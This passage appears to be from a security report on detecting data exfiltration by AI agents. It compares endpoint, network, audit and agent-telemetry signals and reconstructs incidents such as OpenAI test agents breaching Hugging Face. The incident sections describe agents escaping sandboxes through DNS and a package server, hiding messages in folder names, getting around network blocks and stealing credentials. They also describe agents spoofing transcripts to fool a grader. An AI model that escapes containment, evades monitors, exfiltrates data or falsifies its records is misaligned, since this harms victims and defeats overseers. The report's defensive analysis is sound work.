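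BeyondTrust (2026), a security company that investigated the same sandbox, published its findings on 16 March. In an update on 22 April, about five months after Unit 42's report, it said that AWS had taken further steps after the public disclosure and that DNS-based exfiltration was no longer possible. According to haitmg.pl's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a practitioner's account of tests on the service, outside lookups still worked in private-network mode on 26 April if the customer had not set up the DNS firewall. A customer who moved to the private network for better isolation but did not set up the firewall could therefore have had a gap that AWS had closed in the sandbox.

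In the third case, an agent found the gap during training at OpenAI. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's own report, says that on 20 September 2026 the agent was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web and no intended access to the live internet. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot directly, but a web proxy blocked the request. The agent then reached a chatbot through DNS. After a test question succeeded, it sent 18 more, 14 of which contained clues from the task.

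Those clues came from a public blog post, so they were not confidential, but the agent still sent information out of an environment that OpenAI believed was closed. The refused request to the chatbot came before this, so a rule that treated refusals as a warning could have alerted OpenAI earlier.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The whole sequence took at least two hours and 45 minutes, nearly all of it after the alert.

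OpenAI added blocking at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and allowed DNS lookups in that environment only for a limited list of names. It abandoned training that model and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it tested the changes. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October in offline environments.

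## Signals from devices, accounts and the agent's own records

A DNS log can show where an agent was about to connect, but not which file it had opened, whose account it was using or what instructions it was following. An organisation can look for those details on the device, in the network's flow records, in the audit logs of accounts and applications, and in the agent's record of its own work. A theft often leaves traces in several of these places, but each trace may look ordinary until somebody compares it with the others.

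### The device

Security software on an endpoint can record each program that starts, the command that started it, the files it opens or creates, and its connections. It can also record which program started which, known as the process tree. An agent usually runs under the employee's own user account, so the account name doesn't show which of them did something. But if the process tree shows that the agent started the program that opened the customer list, the agent is probably responsible.

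Suspicious patterns include an agent reading files far outside its working folder, searching for passwords and keys, or packing many files into one archive. *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration*, by DTEX, which sells insider-threat monitoring, adds bursts of new processes, disk activity with no sign of a person at the machine, and network requests at repetitive intervals.

Some device records can warn a security team before an agent has read anything. Many agents run in a container, a packaged environment that separates a program from the rest of the machine. Such an agent can read a folder only after the user connects it to the container. DTEX found that connecting a folder takes three steps with one agent, NanoClaw, and that each step leaves its own record. A security team that sees someone connecting a folder of personnel files can ask why before any data moves.

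Software on the device records events as they happen, and a rule that runs there can respond at once. A rule in the SIEM can't respond until the device sends its records, which the device can't do while offline.

DTEX's monitoring program can't see inside a container, but DTEX's researchers found that containers sometimes made agents easier to follow, because the programs that manage the container run outside it and leave records. An agent installed directly on the machine may be harder to follow because it can run as one long-lived process that starts few others. Agents that work through a website are even harder to follow. DTEX's *Uncovering the Top Risks of AI Agents and How to Mitigate Them* warns that if a company doesn't inspect web traffic, a dishonest employee could use one to take data and leave few traces. An agent on an employee's personal laptop leaves no record on the company's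 devices.

### DTEX's simulations with Claude Cowork

DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* gives the most detailed public account of the traces that one commercial agent leaves while moving company data. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, and its Dispatch feature lets a user send it instructions from a phone while it works on a desktop computer. The researchers sent every instruction this way, so that the monitoring program on the computer could record the agent's activity but not the prompts. They describe two cases in detail.

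In the first, Cowork used a browser plugin to open Salesforce, where many companies keep customer and sales records. The employee was already logged in, so the agent didn't have to log in itself. It had Salesforce's AI assistant summarise the sales at risk of falling through, then copied the summary, opened Outlook and pasted it into a draft email. This took 24 minutes, the longest of DTEX's simulations.

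In the second, Cowork packed selected files into an archive and sent it to Anthropic's servers through the Cowork application. This took 10 minutes, the shortest time. DTEX thinks it was faster because the agent didn't need the browser plugin.

CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* reports that the researchers used simple, single-turn prompts and spent 10 to 30 minutes preparing to take the data. Lagonsin (2026), in *Agentic AI can move data in under 30 minutes*, writes that data went from access to transfer within half an hour. That account fits the second case better than the first, which ended with an unsent draft, but some company data did leave in the first case because the browser plugin sent page contents to Anthropic while it worked. Whether that counts as exfiltration depends on whether the company had authorised it.

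DTEX reports no times for people doing the same work, so its times don't show that agents steal data faster than people. An employee could probably paste a sales summary into an email in much less than 24 minutes. The agent's advantage is that it can work while the employee is away from the desk. A DTEX director told CyberScoop that such work took "a couple of hours" six months earlier, but neither the article nor the advisory supports this with measurements.

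The simulations left many traces. The process tree was similar each time. The Claude application started a program called claude.exe with a recognisable set of options. Cowork repeatedly ran a command to check for other developer tools, and it updated session files in the user's profile. The browser plugin's connections to Anthropic carried identifying labels. DTEX could also read the agent's messages to the model, which described its next steps almost word for word, such as finding a particular button on a page. The researchers found 15 patterns common to all the cases they analysed.

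Most of the traces that DTEX describes can identify Cowork but can't show whether it was used to steal data. A single match is worth investigating if the company has banned Cowork. If Cowork is approved, ordinary sessions will match too, which DTEX acknowledges can make detection less effective. A rule to detect theft has to be based on what Cowork did, such as creating an archive and uploading it.

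The records of those actions had serious gaps in the second case. The prompt was on the phone, so the computer had no copy of it. DTEX couldn't directly see which files Cowork had read. Windows recorded that its own kernel, the core of the operating system, had created the archive, not Cowork. An investigator would therefore have had to infer what the employee asked for, which files went into the archive and which program created it. DTEX calls agent activity "highly observable" in a summary of the tests, but this claim is more convincing for recognising Cowork than for reconstructing a theft.

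DTEX also has a commercial interest in the findings. Its first recommendation is to install its own AI monitoring product, and the new detections require its latest software. The researchers knew what the agent was going to do, and they don't report how often normal use of Cowork sets off the detections or how long an analyst would take to notice a theft. The simulations therefore measure how long an agent takes to steal data, but not how long a company takes to detect it. In the earlier worked example, the SIEM took 12.5 minutes on average to raise an alert, by which time the 10-minute transfer would have finished.

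### Network flows

Flow records hold only addresses, times and byte counts, so an analyst would look for an unusually large upload, a destination the device has never contacted, or a machine that normally receives data and has begun sending it. With the default AWS settings described earlier, these records take roughly 15 to 20 minutes to arrive.

Volume is a poor signal when the data goes to the agent's own model provider. An agent that makes 400 requests a day sends about 100 megabytes if each request is 250 kilobytes, the middle of the range that Pye measured for Claude Code. A 5-megabyte customer list would add only 5%, probably less than normal day-to-day variation. The archive in DTEX's second simulation similarly went to Anthropic. DTEX could see a connection to an Anthropic address for files, which is a more specific signal than model traffic, but an employee who attaches a document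 to an ordinary request might create the same record.

New destinations are a more useful signal, at least for agents that normally contact only a few. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Elastic, which sells a SIEM and endpoint protection, notes that the agents controlled their operation through ordinary public services and kept changing which ones they used. A list of known malicious addresses would have been of little use against them. Elastic recommends checking whether a particular program normally contacts a destination. It also has a rule that detects connections to well-known AI models, but recommends using it to learn what normal traffic looks like, not to identify an attack.

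Flow records may show nothing unusual when an agent moves data between two cloud services that employees use all day. In DTEX's first simulation, the laptop would have connected to Salesforce, Microsoft and Anthropic, as it might on any working day. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the transfer may not cross the company's network.

### Accounts and applications

Cloud applications keep audit logs of who read, downloaded or shared a record, and of which programs have received tokens. A token lets a program act for an account without a password. Typical warning signs are an account that normally opens 30 customer records a day and suddenly opens 3,000, or a new token followed within minutes by a large download.

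Some unusual API calls (requests from one program to another) can reveal that somebody is trying out stolen credentials. AWS's GetCallerIdentity call, for example, returns the identity behind a set of credentials. A program the company set up seldom needs this call, but an intruder who has just found a key may well use it to find out whose key it is. One of Elastic's rules raises an alert the first time an identity makes the call. Other Elastic rules flag the use of one access token from several addresses, or rapid reading of secrets in Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines.

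These logs can therefore reveal the use of a stolen key even when every record of the theft is missing. The provider keeps them on its own servers, so an agent on an employee's laptop can't easily delete them. Some services deliver them within minutes, but Microsoft 365 takes 60 to 90 minutes.

The main weakness of account logs with agents is that they often attribute an agent's actions to the wrong actor. In DTEX's test, Cowork used the employee's Salesforce session, so the Salesforce log would probably have attributed the activity to the employee. The volume may not look unusual either. CyberScoop points out that a SharePoint download may not stand out if the employee regularly copies sensitive files to a laptop to work on them. Once the files are on the laptop, an agent can read and send them without adding anything to SharePoint's log.

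Agents can also make bulk reading normal. If an approved agent summarises every customer's file each night through an employee's account, a rule that flags unusually many reads will soon be useless for that account. Giving the agent its own account would keep the employee's baseline separate. That is harder with an agent such as Cowork's browser plugin, which works inside the employee's browser session.

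### The agent's own record

The agent's record can contain the prompt, which the other three sources usually lack. An analyst can then compare what the user asked for with what the agent did. Uploading a folder is suspicious if the user asked for a summary of an email, especially if the upload address came from that email. CyberScoop notes that without a record of prompts, a company may not be able to tell whether the agent malfunctioned or followed malicious instructions.

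OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording and sending telemetry, describes work in spans, each of which records one operation with its start, end and other details. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. If vendors used the same names for these spans, one detection rule could cover several agents. But the conventions still have "Development" status, so the names may change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also makes some of the content optional, so a vendor can follow the conventions and still leave out text that an investigator needs.

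The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI offer for their main agents. Its sources are Anthropic's *Monitoring*, *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* and *Retrieve session transcripts*, OpenAI's announcement of its compliance logs, and *OpenTelemetry events*, a developer's note on Codex by vishnu-oai. A collector is the server that a company sets up to receive the records.

| Record | Plans | What the company gets by default | Stated delay |
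|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code events | No requirement stated | Nothing until someone turns on telemetry, then activity without prompts or commands | Sent every 5 seconds |
| Claude Cowork events | Team and Enterprise | Nothing until an administrator sets a collector, then metadata only in current versions | Real time |
| Transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions | Enterprise | Prompts, replies, tool calls and the text of results, once the company turns on the Compliance API | Typically within minutes |
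| Codex events | No requirement stated | Nothing until someone turns on export, then events with the prompts removed | None stated |
| OpenAI compliance logs | Enterprise | Several kinds of log, including Codex usage | Minutes |

These records can arrive sooner than many of the cloud logs described earlier, but the fastest ones leave out most of the content by default. Anthropic says that each Claude Code event for a completed tool call includes the tool's name, whether it succeeded, how long it took and the size of its input and result. Without the command, a four-second shell command that runs a test looks much like one that uploads a file. The sizes don't reliably distinguish them, because a 60-character command can upload a file of any size. An organisation can choose to record the commands, but Claude Code still shortens any value over 512 characters.

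A company using Cowork may have the metadata but not the prompt, even after turning on content capture. Anthropic says Cowork's events cover tasks that Dispatch starts on a user's computer, which could help with the gap that DTEX found. But Anthropic's help page says that sessions started in the mobile app carry only metadata, and it doesn't make clear which rule applies to Dispatch. A company that relies on these records should send a test instruction from a phone and check whether the text appears in them.

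The transcripts are more complete, and Anthropic stores them for six years by default. It records local sessions on its own servers as requests arrive, so deleting files from the laptop doesn't delete the transcripts. But they cover only employees signed in with the company's Enterprise account. They leave out Claude Code sessions that use a Claude Console API key or run through another cloud provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, and any sessions an intruder runs from a personal account.

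This coverage is new. In March 2026, Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, according to an Anthropic help page. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* dates the new transcripts for local Claude Code sessions to 11 August 2026. A company investigating a theft from spring 2026 may therefore have no transcript.

OpenAI's logs can also become unavailable before an investigation starts. According to Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, the documentation for a tool that copies these logs, the tool can fetch only the last 30 days of several log types, including the Codex log. Breaches in IBM's study took a mean of 183 days to identify, so a company investigating a typical one would need to have kept its own copies.

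Records can also fail to arrive without anyone noticing. According to Anthropic's instructions for programs that run Claude Code, an agent that can't reach the collector keeps working normally and, by default, drops the records without reporting an error to the program. A code project's settings can also turn off Claude Code's logs unless an administrator has locked them on. If a laptop's process tree shows a running agent but the collector receives nothing from it, the security team should find out why.

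An agent's own record may be incomplete or false, so an organisation needs an independent record to check it against. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts of local sessions contain only the exchange with Claude, so they can't confirm what happened on the laptop. For example, a transcript may show that the agent ran a script called cleanup.py and received the reply "done", while the laptop's records could show that the script opened 300 files and connected to an unfamiliar address.

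### Why a sequence stands out

Most steps in a theft are also part of normal work. Agents read confidential files because employees ask them to, compress files to save space and contact new sites to find information. A security team that raised an alert for each of these would mostly be reviewing legitimate tasks. All three steps together are much rarer, especially when the same agent takes them within a few minutes.

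Suppose an agent on a laptop works through the following session. The percentages are invented and show how many harmless sessions contain each event.

| Time | Source | Event | Harmless sessions with this event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05:10 | Endpoint | The agent opens a confidential customer list | 5% |
| 14:06:02 | Endpoint | The agent creates a 12-megabyte archive | 4% |
| 14:06:40 | DNS and flow logs | The laptop contacts a first-seen destination and sends 12 megabytes | 3% |

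If a company has 10,000 harmless sessions a day, three rules that wrongly flag 5%, 4% and 3% of them would produce 500, 400 and 300 false alerts, or 1,200 in total. If these errors were independent, all three rules would flag the same session in 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.006% of sessions, or fewer than one a day.

The three signals aren't independent, because some legitimate jobs involve all of them. An agent preparing documents for a new auditor might read confidential files, compress them and send them to a site that the company has never used. Suppose that 20% of harmless sessions that open a confidential file also create an archive, and 10% of those then contact a first-seen destination. That leaves 10 harmless sessions a day, over 16 times the number given by simple multiplication, but still far fewer than 1,200. If the rule also catches one theft that day, one alert in 11 is real. At 10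 minutes each, an analyst could review all 11 in less than two hours.

The archive and the upload match in size, which makes this session more suspicious. The agent's own record could settle the matter quickly if it contains a prompt asking it to send the files to the auditor. If the prompt asked only for a chart of last month's sales, the analyst should cut off the agent's access before investigating.

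A sequence rule fails if any one of the records is missing. If the company has a 90% chance of recording each step, it records all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The rule would also miss a theft in which the agent sent the file without compressing it. Requiring only the first two steps would avoid some of these misses, but it would also flag the 100 harmless sessions a day that contain both steps in this example.

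The rule also has to wait for the slowest log. Suppose the endpoint records arrive within a minute, the DNS log within 5 minutes and the flow record within 15. Identifying the new destination from the DNS lookup instead of the flow record would save 10 minutes, but the analyst wouldn't yet know how much data had left. Security software on the laptop could in principle observe the file read, the archive and the connection directly, and block the upload without waiting for any log. However, it might also block the agent working for the auditor.

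Besides accurate clocks, the company needs a way to tell which records refer to the same agent, because the flow log has a network address, the endpoint log has a process number and the application's log has an account name. Anthropic's events make part of this easier by including one identifier, prompt.id, in everything that follows from a single prompt. Its documentation recommends sorting events by time, because their numbering can restart when a session resumes. Clearing a conversation's context also starts a new session record, so a rule applied only within one session could miss a theft that continues afterwards. Grouping events by device and user as well would avoid this but bring in more unrelated activity.

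### Elastic's rules and the Hugging Face intrusion

Elastic's analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion shows that a company could in principle detect many of the individual steps with ordinary detection rules. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, then collected credentials and used them to reach other internal systems. Investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Elastic used public reports of the intrusion to match each stage to rules it already offered, including 22 for Kubernetes and AWS.

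The match is plausible, because the agents mostly used familiar methods. A data-processing program that starts a command shell is suspicious whether a person or an agent caused it. But Elastic sells the rules, and it did this work after the details were public. It replayed the intrusion through its own alert-analysis tool using mock data, not Hugging Face's records, and it doesn't claim complete coverage. The exercise shows that relevant rules existed, but not whether they would have fired during the real attack, how soon, or how many false alerts there would have been.

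The attack on Hugging Face provides stronger support for combining signals. Elastic notes that Hugging Face's own AI-assisted triage first detected the attack by connecting signals that individual rules might have left unconnected. This is evidence from a real attack, but it is only one case.

Elastic also argues against relying too heavily on sequences, because an attacker can evade them more easily than rules about a single important outcome, such as a program reading cloud credentials. A company can use both. Events that are rare in legitimate work deserve their own alerts, while common events, such as creating an archive, are useful only in combination. Elastic also advises against exempting everything an approved agent does. If a coding agent causes false alerts by installing packages, the company can exempt the installations and still watch what the agent does with credentials.

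The intrusion also left signs that agents were responsible. The agents repeated commands that had already succeeded, followed skilled steps with malformed commands and left references to the benchmark they were trying to solve. Elastic recommends using such signs to help interpret other alerts, not to block activity. These signs may help an analyst work out who or what is acting, but a harmless agent that has lost track of its task could behave the same way.

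### Monitors that judge a whole session

A written rule finds only the sequences that someone anticipated. A newer kind of monitor uses a language model to judge whether the steps recorded in an agent's session make sense together. Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published results for one such monitor, Dangerous Agent Activity Detection.

The monitor first removes sensitive details such as access keys and user identities from the record. A small, cheap model then screens every session and passes on those that might be dangerous. A more capable model examines these using additional context, such as the employee's role and permissions. Each stage returns a decision with its evidence, a short reason and a confidence score. Running the expensive model on only some sessions keeps the cost down, but it never examines sessions that the first model wrongly clears.

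Snowflake first tried the monitor for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions by staff who test the company's security by attacking its systems. The monitor initially found potentially risky activity by every tester, but raised no alerts after taking into account what they had permission to do. This suggests that context can remove many false alarms, but a monitor that ignored the security testers would have produced the same result. The trial also depended on accurate information about permissions. If the list of approved tests is out of date, the monitor could flag legitimate work or treat an attack as permitted.

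A second trial covered about 12,000 sessions by engineering staff, and the monitor flagged three people. In one case, an agent had gone beyond its task and ended a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms, caused by software development that resembled a search for machines on a network. Two false alarms in so many sessions is encouraging, but the only confirmed case was a disruption, not data theft.

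Snowflake now runs the monitor on about 18,000 of its own agent sessions a day and reports that it flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36 a day. At 10 minutes each, a person would need up to six hours a day to review them. Snowflake doesn't say how many of the flags are correct.

None of these figures gives the share of dangerous sessions that the monitor catches. To estimate that share, Snowflake would need sessions it knew were dangerous, such as simulated thefts hidden among normal work. Snowflake had three other models review every session in its evaluation, including those the monitor had cleared, and sent disagreements to people. This could have found some missed cases, but not those that all the models misjudged in the same way. Snowflake doesn't report how many misses the review found. It plans to sell the monitor, and no outside group appears to have repeated the evaluation.

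The published results also don't cover how quickly the monitor reaches a decision. If it runs only at the end of a session, it can't stop a theft that happens partway through. In a session like DTEX's 10-minute transfer, the archive would be gone before the analysis began. The company could instead run the monitor after every few tool calls, but checking each session 10 times would increase the daily checks from 18,000 to 180,000. The early checks would also have less evidence. After the file read at 14:05:10 in the example, even a very good monitor might detect only that an agent had opened a customer list, which happens in 500 harmless sessions every day.

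## How long it took to notice in real incidents

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and took data. According to chronologies published by the two companies, Hugging Face cut the agents off no more than two and a half days after the first theft, and OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible about nine days after the theft began. One of OpenAI's teams had already seen an agent reaching the internet without permission in May.

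### What OpenAI saw before the theft

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on sandboxes to keep them off the internet. The agents could still install software packages through an internal server running Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began leaving messages for each other on that server in May, during training, and later used it to reach the internet.

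| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | No response reported |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, a search for open network services on other machines | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 5 July | An alert after the package server failed | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
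| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related API calls | Began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face and made the link |

After an alert on 27 June, responders found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. The traffic may have seemed less alarming because they knew it came from a security test, which is supposed to produce attacks. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

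The 5 July alert led to much stronger action. Heavy agent activity had overloaded the package server late the night before, and responders who came to repair it found an unauthorised administrator account. They rebuilt the server, removed a password the agents had shared, and blocked the weakness they had used. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The repairs closed one route out, but agents were still looking for another.

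The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet again, less than 47 hours after the server came back online. On 9 July the network controls also blocked an agent's attempt to connect, and the agent then found a way around them. OpenAI doesn't report that any of these blocked attempts raised an alert.

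All three automated alerts fell on a Saturday or Sunday. OpenAI does not say whether weekend staffing affected its response.

### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI's chronology lists no alert between 5 July and 19 July, although about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message. These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined the agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

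The agents stored seventy thousand messages in five days, about ten a minute, as folder names on a server they had permission to use. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents that installed packages through the same server, so counting requests could have shown little change. A rule that flagged new folders with long names would have had a better chance of catching the messages, but somebody would have had to anticipate this use of folder names to write it.

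The alert that finally led to a full response came from a different attack. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found a signing key that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to regain administrator access. They then broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the theft from Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Without this second attack, OpenAI might have learned of the theft only when Hugging Face traced it.

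The investigation led to an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had kept stolen credentials. Some belonged to Hugging Face, and on 20 July OpenAI asked the company to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference that Hugging Face replied it had already done so because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and they made the link by comparing records.

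Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, but the two companies did not make the connection until three days later.

| Interval at OpenAI | Length |
|---|---|
| First sighting of forbidden internet access (26 May) to the link (20 July) | 55 days |
| Renewed internet access (8 July) to the decisive alert (19 July) | 11 days |
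| First theft from Hugging Face (11 July) to the link (20 July) | 9 days |
| Decisive alert to the first runs being stopped (both 19 July) | 5 hours 34 minutes |

OpenAI took nine days to notice the theft from Hugging Face. The 55 days are how long a known warning sign went without anyone understanding what it could lead to, and that delay may matter more to an organisation running its own agents.

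Even the shortest interval in the table was long enough for the agents to do damage. The alert fired at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about 5 a.m. in San Francisco. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud stores. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine outside their container. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, three minutes after one agent solved the test problem it was working on.

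### Hugging Face's weekend

The first confirmed transfer from Hugging Face was at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when a server returned its settings, including secret keys, to an agent. All but the last of the times below come from OpenAI's chronology.

| Time (UTC) | What had left or happened | Time since first transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 04:38 | A server's settings and keys | 0 |
| Saturday 05:04 | The credentials are on the agents' message board | 26 minutes |
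| Saturday 20:18 | A key to the company's private network | 15 hours 40 minutes |
| Sunday 16:18 | Database passwords, messaging tokens and dozens of outside API keys | 35 hours 40 minutes |
| Sunday 17:28 | A private dataset of 731 megabytes reaches OpenAI's test environment | 36 hours 50 minutes |
| Monday 00:50 | Private source code | 44 hours 12 minutes |
| Monday 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cut access | 57 hours 36 minutes |

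If Hugging Face had recognised the intrusion and cut access within a day, it would probably have prevented the theft of the source code and the large dataset. Other agents had the first credentials after 26 minutes, which is too soon for most people to respond. The large dataset was in OpenAI's environment for about eight days before OpenAI knew that its agents had stolen anything.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the statement of 16 July, doesn't give the time of the first alert or of anyone's response to it. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, puts the last action at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut the agents off, and someone must have recognised the intrusion before doing that. Hugging Face's detection latency was therefore at most 57 hours and 36 minutes, and could have been much less if staff spent some of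 that time investigating before they acted.

Hugging Face said in its statement that its triage connected the signals that revealed the attack, as Elastic noted. But according to noze's summary of Hugging Face's later report, dated 27 July, several layers of the company's defences, including its SIEM, produced signals during the attack. The system did not raise their priority as it should have, and nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the connection came late. They also mean that Hugging Face had more evidence over the weekend than it acted on.

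After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". The wording suggests that serious signals could previously take longer to reach someone, perhaps until Monday if they came at a weekend, though the company doesn't say so. The busiest day of the intrusion was the Saturday, which accounted for 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered.

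### Finding out what had gone

An organisation can recognise a theft weeks before it knows what the thief took. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that somebody had reached internal datasets and credentials, but it was still working out whether these included customers' data. It gave the answer on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), two weeks after it had cut off the intruder's access.

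According to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related test called CyberGym, and the only customer records they read concerned search queries. In its chronology, OpenAI adds four private code repositories and labels one transfer on 13 July "large-scale exfiltration". noze reports that network flow logs ruled out bulk extraction, but that finding concerns an internal database, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI.

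Hugging Face got much of this detail by luck. The agents had worked from a server belonging to a customer of another company, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the attack. It could then match the agents' commands with its own records. A victim without those logs would have had only its own records, where much of the evidence was unreadable because the agents had encoded their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after working out the key.

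The volume of logs was another obstacle, so Hugging Face used language models to analyse them. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, and says this finished in hours work that would usually take days. It doesn't say how long the refusals delayed it. A security team that plans to use a model in an investigation should test it on real attack logs beforehand, because a refusal during an incident adds to the delay.

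### How far to trust the reconstruction

Timelines given to the minute can be less certain than they look. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents running commands with full control of the outside server from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI gives 11:34 as the first confirmed time for the same kind of access. The gap is more than seven hours, though the companies may have used different evidence or standards of proof. An error of that size hardly affects an interval of nine days, but it would make any claim about whether somebody responded within 30 minutes meaningless.

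Wijk and colleagues' account shows why such reconstructions are difficult, even with the operator's help. They worked from about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries. A small fraction of the agents' activity was missing. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI in six days. They reconstructed the timestamps in their charts and say these may contain small errors. They went back to OpenAI twice for more data and substantially revised their account each time.

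The agents had also tampered with some of the records. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another, in order to fool the program that scored the test. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain clear evidence of this. The investigators found only small trials, and preparing the deception left visible traces, but they could not rule out having missed larger cases. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, so both statements can be true only if they refer to different logs.

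None of this outside work tested OpenAI's account of its own alerts. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's investigation process, and their data came almost entirely from 7 July onwards. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI hired, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI doesn't say whether those included the sighting in May or the decision on 27 June. Both events reflect badly on OpenAI, which is a reason to believe its account of them. There may have been other early signals that nobody has found or reported.

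Early statements are a particularly poor guide to detection time. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was accurate, but the post did not mention the signals in May and June. A reader could have counted a delay of several days and could not have known about the 55-day delay.

### OpenAI's 30-minute target

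OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring system finds something concerning. The system, which OpenAI is extending, monitors its models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and their tool use. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

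Together, the limits allow about an hour from the monitor's finding to a pause. On 19 July, the pause would have come by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents had read the 956 secrets.

The second limit matters more than the first, because responders had enough time on 27 June. They knew the alert was real and decided to let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have to pause the run after the same finding, because staff must now justify continuing a run rather than stopping it. OpenAI also plans to say in advance who may pause or end a run, and is working on a way to end one automatically if nobody answers the page.

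Both limits start only once concerning activity has surfaced, so neither covers the time before the monitor notices anything. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is made in hindsight, about a system that OpenAI improved after studying the incident. It is also imprecise. The agents regained internet access more than three days before the breach, so a page one day before the breach would have come more than two days after they regained access.

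The promise is a burden to keep if the monitor raises many false alarms, and OpenAI has not published its false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of 20,000 harmless runs, staff would receive 20 false alerts. At up to 30 minutes each, clearing them would take as much as 10 hours, and if staff fell behind, they would have to pause legitimate research.

In the first test in practice, the DNS case of 20 September, the alert came within the 30 minutes, but stopping the run took far longer.

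### Four other cases

Other incidents are much less well documented. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had caused breaches during evaluations from April onwards. Tests of Google's Gemini led to breaches in May.

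In 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September from activity on its own service.

An empty cell in the table means the answer is unknown. The Hugging Face intrusion has two rows because the victim and the operator noticed it at different times.

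| Case | Start | First signal | Recognition | Who noticed | Did data leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | Yes |
| Hugging Face intrusion, at OpenAI | 11 July 2026 | Around 26 May | 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | Yes |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | | August 2026 | | |
| Anthropic evaluations | April 2026 | | By 30 July 2026 | | |
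| Gemini tests | May 2026 | | | | |
| GTG-1002 | 2025 | | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | Yes, from some targets |

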